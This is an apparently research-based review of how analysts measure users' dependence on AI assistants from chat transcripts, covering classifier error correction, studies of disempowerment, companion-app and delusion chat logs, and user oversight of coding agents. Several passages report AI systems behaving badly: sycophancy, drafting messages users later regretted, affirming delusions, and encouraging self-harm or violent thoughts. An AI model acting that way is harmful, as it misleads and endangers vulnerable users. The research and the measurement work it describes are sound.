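Analysts have to estimate the classifier's error rates by comparing its labels with human ones, and a rare label requires a very large sample. Suppose people read 10,000 conversations that are not severe and find that the classifier wrongly flagged 10. The estimated false-positive rate is 0.1%, but given sampling error alone, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. Putting those two values into the formula gives prevalences of 0.16% and 0.01%, respectively.

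Much smaller tests are adequate for common labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others. To reflect the uncertainty in these rates, the study repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time with randomly varied error rates and a new random selection of papers. That false-positive rate is tolerable for a common label, but for one with a true prevalence of 0.1% it would yield about 35 false flags for every correct one.

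The correction also fails when a classifier can barely distinguish true cases from others. The formula's denominator is then close to zero, so small errors in the estimated rates can change the result greatly (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge recognised only about a fifth of the defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and prevalence cannot be calculated from zero flags. A study that finds almost no dependence therefore shows little unless it also shows that its classifier would have recognised dependence.

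### How a changing error rate creates a false trend

Many analysts care less about the exact level of dependence than about whether it is rising. A flawed classifier can reliably show the direction of change only if its error rates stay the same from one period to the next.

Suppose that severe dependence stays at 0.1% from one year to the next, but users start thanking the AI with exaggerated phrases such as "I can't live without you". The classifier's false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the flagged share rises from 0.19% to 0.29%. On a chart, this would look like a 53% increase in severe dependence, although only the way users thank the AI has changed.

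Correcting the second year's figure with the first year's error rates makes matters worse:

> (0.2898% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.21%

The corrected estimate of dependence roughly doubles, from 0.10% to 0.21%. The formula subtracts only the old level of false positives, so it counts all the additional ones as real cases.

Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. If the classifier's false-positive rate is 0.05% in one language and 0.2% in another, measured dependence could be twice as high among speakers of the second language even if the true rates are equal. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifier only on English conversations, so its error rates in other languages are unknown. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* assumes that the error rates measured on its test pairs, which all involved AI reviewers, also apply to pairs of human reviewers. It calls this assumption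 plausible but untested.

The classifier can change too, for instance when its provider updates the underlying model. Dobi and colleagues keep the same model version where possible and send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. If prevalence seems to jump, they label the same items again and have experts check the most influential ones before accepting the change as real. As a rule of thumb, they apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example of severe dependence, that rate is more than half the measured prevalence. The false trend in that example came from a change in users' language, so keeping the model version fixed would not have prevented it. Detecting the error would have required new human labels from each period.

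### Combining human and machine labels

The simplest alternative is to ignore the classifier and have people label a random sample. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that this gives unbiased but imprecise estimates. Among 10,000 random conversations, about 10 would be severe, and the plausible range for prevalence would be 0.05% to 0.18%. Some researchers replace the classifier's labels with human ones where they have them and keep the rest. This leaves nearly all of the classifier's errors in the data, even though the estimate looks more precise.

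Newer methods use the human labels to measure the machine's errors and then adjust the overall result. One of them is *prediction-powered inference*, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* writes in this form:

> estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (machine share in all conversations − machine share in the sample)

Suppose that people label 1,000 random conversations and find that users hand over the whole task in 38% of them. The classifier puts 44% of the same 1,000 conversations in this category, and 45% of all conversations. The sample therefore probably has slightly too few of these conversations. With λ set to 1, the corrected estimate is 38% + 1 × (45% − 44%) = 39%. Analysts choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the classifier's labels are only weakly correlated with the human labels, λ falls towards zero and the estimate stays close to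 the human figure of 38%.

*Design-based supervised learning*, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, gives every conversation a corrected value that analysts can use in further calculations, such as a comparison between new and long-standing users. For a conversation that nobody has checked, the value is a prediction based on the machine's label. For one that a person has checked, it is:

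> corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of being checked

Suppose ten similar conversations all show dependence (a human label of 1), but the prediction for each is only 0.2, and people check one in ten. The checked conversation gets 0.2 + (1 − 0.2) / 0.1 = 8.2, and the other nine keep 0.2. These values are wrong for the individual conversations, but they add up to 10, so their average is correct at 1. Dividing by 0.1 applies the error found in the checked conversation to the nine that nobody checked as well. The estimate is correct on average however bad the predictions are, although poor predictions make it less precise.

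Conversations can have different probabilities of being checked, which helps a lot when a label is rare. Dobi and colleagues sampled risky-looking items more often, then gave them less weight to compensate. Their samples contained 6 to 11 times as many true violations as samples drawn without regard to risk.

In the example of severe dependence, people could check 1,000 of the 2,849 flagged conversations, which would estimate the number of correct flags, 1,350, to within about 70. They could then check 10,000 of the unflagged conversations and should expect to find one missed case. Each missed case would represent about 150 conversations, so the estimated total would be 1,350 if they found none, 1,500 if they found one and 1,800 if they found three. The plausible range for prevalence would then be roughly 0.09% to 0.12%, far narrower than the range from checking 10,000 conversations chosen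 at random.

These methods require that every conversation have some chance of being checked and that the analyst know what that chance is. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* adds that the full set of documents must be available from the start. For results that arrive continuously, *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a version that stays valid if analysts keep looking at the estimate and stop once it is precise enough, whereas ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee. The same paper also cautions that different language models often make the same mistakes, so a second model is a poor substitute for a human check.

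The human labels must also be right, and the two raters of task completion show that they may not be. A common solution is to have two people label each conversation and ask an expert to settle their disagreements. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the method to cases where an expert reviews only some of the labels. In the paper's tests, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, as long as the ordinary labels were informative. But the expert must also review some cases on which the two people agree, since both may have made the same mistake. Even then, the result is an estimate of how often the expert would apply the label, so it will still leave out people who never mention their dependence if the labelling instructions miss them.

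For private chats, the hardest requirement to meet is that every conversation must have a chance of being checked. Sharma and colleagues drew their test conversations from those on which users had submitted feedback, and Hicke and Tomlinson used a public collection. Both choices protected users' privacy but left most of the conversations under study with no chance of being checked. People who rate answers may write differently from people who never do. Sharma and colleagues also used conversations with feedback to test their screen, and 22% of those passed it, compared with 7% of the main sample.

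A provider could ask a random selection of users for permission to have someone read one of their conversations. Many would refuse, perhaps especially those who had confided the most. But the provider's classifier can label conversations from both groups without showing anyone the text, so analysts could compare how often it flags users who agree and users who refuse. A large difference would be a reason not to apply error rates from the first group to the second. A small difference would be reassuring but would not prove that the error rates were equal.

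## When users say they depend on the AI

Some users tell an assistant that they depend on it, writing that they can't make a decision alone or that running out of messages distresses them. Others come back to say they regret sending a message the AI wrote. Remarks like these are the strongest evidence of dependence in a transcript, because the analyst doesn't have to infer a state of mind from how often someone chats.

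Users' remarks about depending on the AI support different claims. A user who says they can't choose lunch without asking it, or that they panic as a message limit approaches, is describing dependence. A user who says they regret a message probably relied on the AI too much once, and may manage well without it. None of these remarks shows that the user has lost a skill.

### Harm that could happen

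Sharma and colleagues looked for such remarks in a sample of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They mainly wanted to know how often a conversation *disempowers* a user, which they define as making the user's beliefs less accurate, or making their judgements or actions depart from their own values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

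A transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *potential*, meaning that the conversation was of a kind that could disempower someone. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes what patients believe about their health, so the potential is always there, but most patients come to no harm. Disempowerment is *actualised* when the user adopts a false belief or acts against their own values. The signs of this in a transcript are users expressing regret or saying they acted on something untrue.

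The model also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including reliance on the AI. Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

| What the model rated | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Potential to distort value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
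| Potential to distort actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user no longer knows who they are without the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user can't get through the day without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | The user submits completely to the AI's wisdom | 1 in 3,900 |

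Even at these low rates, a chatbot that handled 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

The subject of the conversation made a large difference. At least one kind of potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and below 1% of those on software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. Labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide, but the definitions explain some of it. The scale for actions counts help with a technical task as "none", so a programmer who accepts every line of code unread would add nothing to the software figure. These figures therefore don't show that programmers rely on AI less than people with relationship problems do.

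### What users with signs of reliance wrote

The model classified 3,850 conversations, about 1 in 390, as showing moderate or severe reliance. Nearly all involved intensive use of the AI for support, and compulsive use was also common. Many users dismissed other sources of help, for instance by calling therapy useless, or told the AI that only it understood them. Many were also distressed about message limits or losing a conversation. Fewer said they preferred the AI to people or asked its permission for everyday activities. In one group of severe cases, users wanted the AI to tell them whether to shower or eat first.

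These descriptions are less exact than they look because Sharma and colleagues had a model look for the signs in summaries of 70 clusters of conversations, not in the conversations themselves. If a summary mentions distress about message limits, the whole cluster may count towards that sign, including conversations in which nobody mentioned limits. The phrases in the summaries illustrate what users wrote but are not direct quotations.

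The same method showed that most of these users had some other support, with gaps that the AI filled. In about a quarter of the conversations, other support had collapsed because the user had nobody, was estranged from family or had rejected their help. A smaller share had robust support and still relied heavily on the AI, so isolation can't be the whole explanation. Transcripts also don't show whether the isolated users turned to AI because they were alone or withdrew from people after they started using it.

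Conversations rated higher for reliance were also rated higher for disempowerment potential. This would be expected if reliance makes people easier to mislead. But the same model rated both from the same text, so an unusually dramatic conversation could have raised both ratings.

### Signs that harm did happen

Sharma and colleagues found signs of actualised distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of the conversations in their sample (roughly 720) and of actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). In the first group, users had come to believe in conspiracies or secret surveillance, and some had ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. In the second, users had typically sent a partner or relative a message drafted by the AI and then regretted it. Some wrote that the message didn't sound like them, or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

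Most users with distorted beliefs kept those beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with signs of distorted beliefs got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, while those in which users had acted against their values got a smaller share. Searching transcripts for regret will therefore miss many of the users the AI misled most.

That is one reason why Sharma and colleagues call their rates of actualised harm a lower bound. Another is that users may never express regret, or may do so only in a new conversation, which the analysis treats as unrelated. Their results on value judgements show that cases are easily missed. They found no actualised distortion of value judgements among the 1.5 million conversations, but some cases must exist, because they report how users rated them in the feedback data.

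"Lower bound" is too strong a term for the published rate, because the classifier may have flagged some cases wrongly as well as missed others. If half of the 270 flags for actions were wrong and the classifier had missed nothing, the true rate would be 0.009%, half the published one. The missed cases probably outnumber the false ones, but nobody has measured either.

Even a genuine statement of regret doesn't establish what caused the bad outcome. A man who sends his girlfriend an AI-written ultimatum may blame the wording when she leaves, even if she had already decided to go. His remark is good evidence that he sent the message and wishes he hadn't, but much weaker evidence that using his own words would have led to a better result.

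### Silence is not independence

The reliance scale captures only dependence that users mention, and people usually notice that they depend on something when it fails. A heavy user whose assistant is always available may have no reason to mention dependence for years. Someone who uses AI far less but runs out of messages while upset might write a sentence that is rated "severe". Counting statements of need tends to pick out people who talk to the AI about their feelings, and they may not be the people who would cope worst without it.

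### A statement of need is not proof of harm

A user who claims to depend on the AI may be playing a role. Sharma and colleagues found creative role play among the conversations in which users seemed to treat Claude as an authority. They also found 15 to 20 cases in which phrases such as "Problem solved, my master" appeared in code or in Claude's own replies. In one cluster of severe attachment, only just over half of the users said explicitly that the relationship was real and not role play.

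The user's need for the AI may also be temporary, and a single conversation can't show whether it lasted. Someone whose partner has just died might write that only the AI is keeping them going, but no longer need it a few months later. Severe vulnerability was about eight times as common as severe reliance in the December sample, so the sample included plenty of people in crisis who might have written something like this.

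Or the AI may be making up for a disability. Suppose a woman with a brain injury asks an assistant every morning to put washing, eating and taking her medicine in order. She might well write that her brain "cannot hold structure alone", a phrase from the summary of severe reliance. She depends on the AI much as other people depend on glasses, but it didn't cause her difficulty and she would be worse off without it. To distinguish her from someone who can no longer plan a morning because of using AI, an analyst would have to know how each of them managed before they started using it.

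### Companion chats over several sessions

Researchers can find out whether a need lasts by collecting longer chat histories from people who agree to share them. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chats donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. People use these apps for company, emotional support or conversations with invented characters. The researchers treat emotional reliance as a problem when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, and they keep such behaviour separate from any harm that follows. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours and 35 kinds of harm. They recorded a harm only if the chat linked it to the AI, so a user's existing sadness about a job loss did not count.

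Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of storytelling, which left 114 from 110 adults. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of these, and signs of harm appeared in 12 (10.5%).

The 63.2% is easy to misread as a rate of dependence. The most widespread behaviour, present in about half of all the transcripts, was treating the AI as a genuine companion. One user qualified by asking it for a story about its life as a spy. Another common behaviour was talking about one's private life. Signs closer to dependence were much rarer:

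| Behaviour | Transcripts, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Seeking comfort or emotional support from the AI itself | 16 |
| Letting the AI settle emotionally important judgements | 13 |
| Calling the AI the only one who can meet a need | 5 |
| Having no need to talk to other people | 5 |
| Fearing that the AI no longer cares | 2 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 |

The behaviours were also very unevenly spread. Five transcripts contained 61% of all the messages in which annotators found one.

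Overreliance and harm overlap partly because the list of harms includes "dependency". Annotators found dependency in 6 of the 12 transcripts, making it the most common harm after negative emotions. In one example, a woman thanked the chatbot for a conversation that had brought her relief. Another user wrote that she felt sad to be venting to an AI because she had nobody else. This is better evidence of a problem, though her loneliness may have come first. Some fiction also remained among the 12 cases, one of which centred on an imaginary break-up with the chatbot.

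Although the study set out to examine histories over many sessions, most were short. Of the 63 people whose data included usable times, half had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less, and the median number of sessions was two. That may be why compulsive return appeared only once. Nguyen and colleagues say that studying such behaviour requires evidence from multiple sessions, and they suggest adding usage data and users' own reports.

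### Users who suffered delusions

The Stanford-led study *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined much longer chat histories. It analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. About half believed in invented scientific theories, such as travel faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. All of them had come to treat the chatbot as a being with feelings or awareness. For some users, journalists or interviews had confirmed the events described in the chats. Most transcript studies lack such evidence about users' lives offline.

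The way the 19 people were chosen limits what anyone can conclude from their chats. Some answered a survey that asked for volunteers and mentioned unintended harm from chatbots. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and several had already appeared in the news. Moore and colleagues then excluded chats that showed no sign of delusion. All 19 histories contain delusions because they were selected that way, so the study can't show how many chatbot users become delusional. It also had no comparison group of ordinary heavy users.

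In the histories, conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking. But people already having a long, intimate conversation may also be more likely both to declare their love and to continue. Moore and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

Their checks on the labels show again that a statement can mean something other than what it appears to. Two researchers read all 133 messages that a model had flagged as expressing violent thoughts and agreed with only 82 of the labels. For suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69 of 81. Teaching the model to tell role play from sincere statements took many rounds of revision. But discarding everything that looks like fiction would also be a mistake, because one participant began by writing stories with the chatbot and came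 to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

### How common emotional reliance is on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a rate for users in general, which neither donated chats nor volunteers can provide. It reports that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These signs include an exclusive attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so 0.15% would be at least 1.2 million people.

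The two percentages together suggest that the label is often based on little text. If the average user sends 50 messages a week, and 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users are flagged, then each flagged user has 10 flagged messages on average. A user could send that many in a week because of a lasting attachment or during one bad evening.

OpenAI also says it accepts some false positives to catch more true cases, and with a label this rare, false positives could make up much of the 0.15%. We can't tell from these figures whether ChatGPT users are more or less dependent than Claude users, because OpenAI counts people and messages while Sharma and colleagues count conversations. They also define dependence differently, with OpenAI focusing on attachment and Sharma and colleagues on coping without the AI.

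The estimate dates from October 2025, when OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable because its definitions and tools would change. Its work has since moved towards risks that emerge over long conversations. OpenAI describes tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Its method for recognising danger from context covers self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance.

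### Whether this amounts to attachment or addiction

Research on whether people become attached or addicted to AI is thin, though both words come easily to readers of these transcripts. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a critical review, in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. According to the review, these bonds can mean a great deal to people, but the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review instead describes a wide spectrum of involvement.

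Studies of chatbot addiction usually look for *salience* (the activity dominates a person's life), *tolerance* (they need more and more of it), *withdrawal* (they suffer when they stop) and disruption to normal life. Distress about a message limit resembles withdrawal, but one conversation can't show that someone's use has been growing or that their job has suffered. According to the July 2026 review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, many studies use the addiction framework even though there is no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction.

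*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that researchers often adapt questionnaires about AI dependence from scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction. Some of these questionnaires may fail to distinguish needing the AI emotionally from needing it to get things done, so an accountant who can't finish the month's books without AI could score about the same as a widower who can't sleep without talking to it.

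An October 2026 editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, proposes a narrower test. The test is whether a person can adapt when one particular AI relationship changes or ends, and whether failing to adapt predicts lasting distress or trouble in daily life. Grief at losing a companion would not be enough. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis, not an established condition.

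None of this contradicts the people who say they can't cope without AI. A person can be dependent without meeting any definition of addiction, and 12 inconclusive studies don't show that addiction never occurs. But given those studies, a company or journalist who finds 3,850 worrying conversations should not report finding 3,850 addicts.

### Finding cases and judging the AI's replies

Users' explicit statements about dependence are most useful for finding people who may need attention. Moore and colleagues recommend using their labelling tool to produce broad statistics or to filter messages before a human reads them. Nguyen and colleagues found that freely available models could detect 12 of their 14 behaviours reasonably well in test sets where one message in five was a true case. In ordinary traffic, where true cases are rarer, a much larger share of the flags would be wrong. The models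 never detected the two rarest behaviours, compulsive return and having no need to talk to others.

Mistakes matter because an intervention can also do harm. If an app interrupts a relationship that a lonely user finds helpful, the user loses that help. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want stronger evidence for more intrusive steps. A recurring pattern in the chats could justify a question that invites the user to think for themselves first, but automated detection alone should never justify a high-stakes step.

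Users' statements that they depend on the AI also help analysts compare conversation topics, as long as the rates are comparable. The high rate of these statements in conversations about relationships is a good reason for a provider to examine how its assistant gives relationship advice.

Transcripts are best at showing what the AI did, because they contain every word of its replies. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs through *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement and flattery, and their actions by writing complete scripts for them to send. Users usually asked for these things and seldom objected. In the Stanford histories, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after only 56% of the 69 messages with suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or enabled self-harm after about 10%. Such replies are failures whatever the user went on to do. For violent thoughts, Moore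 and colleagues report two different figures for how often the chatbot encouraged them, 17% and 33%, and use the higher one in their own summary.

Researchers can also test how an AI replies without waiting for users. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They then selected the answers rated highest by a *preference model*, a program that scores replies during training. This did not much change how common disempowering replies were, so this part of training did little to discourage them.

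OpenAI had clinicians compare replies in difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance. The clinicians judged that a new version of GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. Across this and the other mental health topics, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

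## Judging whether users check the AI's work

Most users never tell an assistant how much they depend on it, so analysts have to judge from users' actions whether they check its work. These actions include accepting an answer, editing it, questioning it or interrupting the AI. Accepting nearly everything is weak evidence that a user isn't checking, because almost all the answers may have been right. Liu and colleagues addressed this problem by planting wrong answers.

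### An experiment with planted errors

Liu and colleagues recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, and gave them a chat assistant built on GPT-4. The task filled the left half of the screen, with the assistant and a search engine on the right. Participants had 15 minutes for each of these tasks:

| Task | Planted errors | Overreliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their value for survival on the moon or in a desert | A plausible but wrong ranking, with false reasons (matches matter on the moon because oxygen is scarce) | How much worse the person's ranking was with the AI than without it |
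| Summarise a 700-word science article | 11 altered facts (sneezing flushes out cells, not particles) | Share of the errors left in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong ticket prices | Share of the errors left in the plan |

Participants could catch the errors from general knowledge in the first task, by rereading the article in the second, and by searching the web in the third. The ranking score comes closest to the strict definition of overreliance, because everyone also did a ranking without the AI. The other two scores are less exact. For example, an error may be missing from a summary because the participant noticed it or because they happened to leave out the sentence containing it.

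A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, keystroke, copy, paste and deletion, as well as pauses of more than three seconds. Liu and colleagues cut these recordings into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used a machine-learning model to group similar ones. They kept 54 of the 154 groups, those in which the overreliance scores of some participants predicted the scores of others. Five patterns emerged:

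| Behaviour | Task | Participants with high overreliance | Participants with low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Did not show this pattern | Scrolled through the task and paused before using the AI |
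| Consulting the AI | Ranking | Went back to the AI's answer for each item | Read the answer, then ranked the items on their own |
| Moving around the page | Summary | Scrolled quickly to an obvious spot and pasted a long passage | Placed the cursor precisely and changed individual words |
| Hesitating | Ranking | Paused, asked the AI follow-up questions, then adopted its answer | Did not show this pattern |

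Pasting is linked to overreliance partly because pasting a paragraph also copies any errors in it. An analyst would want to know whether the user then corrected the paragraph, but a transcript doesn't show this or how far the user scrolled.

Follow-up questions are the only one of the five patterns that an analyst could recognise with any confidence from a transcript alone, but they are also the pattern most likely to mislead the analyst.

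### When a question is not a check

Nine participants showed the hesitation pattern. They stopped working on the ranking for a while, then wrote and rewrote a question to the AI, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant argued with the AI about the points they disagreed on and reported that "it convinced me."

In a transcript, these participants would look like careful users because they noticed that something might be wrong, but they asked only the AI that had made the error. A question in a chat shows that the user had a doubt or was curious, not that they checked the answer or ended up with the right one.

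Liu and colleagues instructed the AI to defend its errors, which made such questions unusually unhelpful. They argue that this is fairly realistic, as models often stick to a wrong answer when challenged. But if the assistant had admitted its mistake, the same question would have been a successful check. How much questioning helps therefore depends on the model, and we can't estimate how often it fails with a current model from an experiment in which GPT-4 was told to persist.

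There are other reasons not to treat the five patterns as a test for overreliance. The participants were mostly young and from universities, the tasks had no serious consequences, and each pattern appeared in only one or two tasks. Participants had to use the AI and faced a tight time limit, so someone who pasted quickly may have been trying to finish in time. The analysis also gave every part of a recording the score for the whole task, so any careful work in a session scored as careless was counted as careless too. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance, and they warn that the same behaviour may carry different risks for different people.

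### Who directs the work and who adapts it

Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, one of the outside groups that worked with Anthropic's data, studied real conversations from April and May 2026. According to Anthropic, the lab found that in over half of them, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. In the conversations the lab studied, people were most likely to bring them to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions.

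This finding shows how much harm an unchecked mistake could do, but not how often people fail to check. A tenant who asks Claude to explain a lease clause may be about to sign the lease or preparing to meet a lawyer the next day.

The SALT Lab also found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations, with Claude assisting, and that they usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word. Both results suggest that users don't just passively accept what they get, but people can direct work without checking it. For example, a landlord can specify every point a letter should cover and still miss that Claude got the notice period wrong. The lab found that people who direct the work vary in how much they understand of Claude's output.

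Adaptation is closer to checking, but much of it happens in another program after the transcript has ended. An analyst can see it only when the user asks for changes in the chat, mentions having made some, or pastes an edited version back in. Comparing that version with the AI's text would show what changed. But people who return with an edited version probably edit more than those who never return, so a rate based on them would be too high for everyone else.

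A label for whether users adapt the AI's work also needs a "can't tell" option for conversations that end with the draft, and readers would need to know how often the model applied it. The type of account matters too, because Anthropic left out team and enterprise plans, where a colleague might be more likely to review the work.

A user can visibly adapt the AI's work and still miss its errors. The landlord might ask for a friendlier tone and then send a letter with the wrong notice period. An edit is evidence of checking only if it concerns something that could be wrong.

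Friction is also ambiguous. The SALT Lab found that people often had difficulty working with Claude, but that the difficulty was often productive. A failed attempt helped them notice that their request was unclear and improve it. An analyst who counted every complaint or repeated request as a failure would misclassify some of the users who were most involved in the work.

### Finished documents and code

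Users seem to question the AI less when it hands them something that looks finished. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) had a model look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026. In 12.3% of these, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. The table compares those conversations with the rest:

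| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

People gave more instructions but challenged the result less. Anthropic offers three possible explanations. A polished result may look as if it needs no checking. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing the layout of an app. Or people may check the result outside the chat, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

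The last explanation deserves a lot of weight for code. Users can check a program by running it, and if it works, they have no reason to write anything. If it fails, they will probably paste in the error message and ask for a fix. A classifier might well count that as refining the work, which became more common, rather than checking facts, which became rarer. Some of the apparent decline in checking could therefore be a change in the kind of checking people do. Users can't test a legal letter by running it, so it is more worrying if they write nothing after receiving one.

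The index is based on 24 behaviours that its creators associate with good use of AI. Thirteen of these take place outside the chat, such as considering the consequences before sharing something the AI wrote, and Anthropic calls some of them arguably the most consequential. Users may also compare an answer with what they already know without typing anything.

Anthropic also found that users questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often in conversations where they refined the work as in those where they did not. It reasonably recommends treating a first answer as a starting point. However, refining the work makes conversations longer, which may explain part of the 5.6-fold difference. Suppose a user questions one answer in 20, at random. The chance that they question at least one is about 10% in a conversation with two answers and 40% in one with ten, although they are no more careful about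 any single answer. An analyst could avoid this problem by measuring the share of answers that users question.

### Agents that act on their own

*Agents* are AI systems that use tools to act, for instance by editing files or running commands. They leave the user with far more to supervise. In Claude Code, users have been able to approve each action or let all of them through automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience:

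| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves every action automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Both behaviours become more common with experience, although one looks like less oversight and the other like more.

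Anthropic thinks that experienced users supervise Claude differently from beginners. A beginner who approves each action can stop a bad one before it happens, so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets Claude work, watches, and interrupts when something goes wrong.

The less comforting reading is that users have replaced a check on every action with an occasional interruption. Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. If the proportions are the same for experienced users, only about 3% of their turns include an interruption that supplies context or a correction. That may be enough if Claude seldom makes mistakes, but Anthropic's figures can't show whether it is, because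 they don't include the mistakes that nobody noticed. The comparison also involves different people, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start.

Users who approve each action by hand may not check carefully either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. An acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether they caught the bad requests, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one request was to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The other 86.4% accepted something they should have rejected, so this rate directly measures overreliance under the looser definition.

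Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Repetition may have made them less attentive, but the people who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and might have been more careful with their own files. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Still, the 13.6% rate would have to more than triple before most people caught such a command in their own work.

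Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Some must have done so because they changed their minds, not because the plan had an error, but the rejections show that someone who approves commands by reflex may still read the plan behind them. An analyst who combined plan approvals with command approvals would miss this.

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in a mode where a separate program reviews each action and blocks risky ones. Users previously had to choose automatic approval, but many now get a form of it by default, so a rise in automatic approval after that date is very weak evidence about how much they trust the AI.

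### Choices with no right answer

Planted errors can't test whether users think for themselves when several answers are defensible. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert makes such choices and the agent does the rest. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in causal inference. The specialists spent about an hour with Claude Code, estimating whether a farm advice programme had worked and recommending whether to expand or end it.

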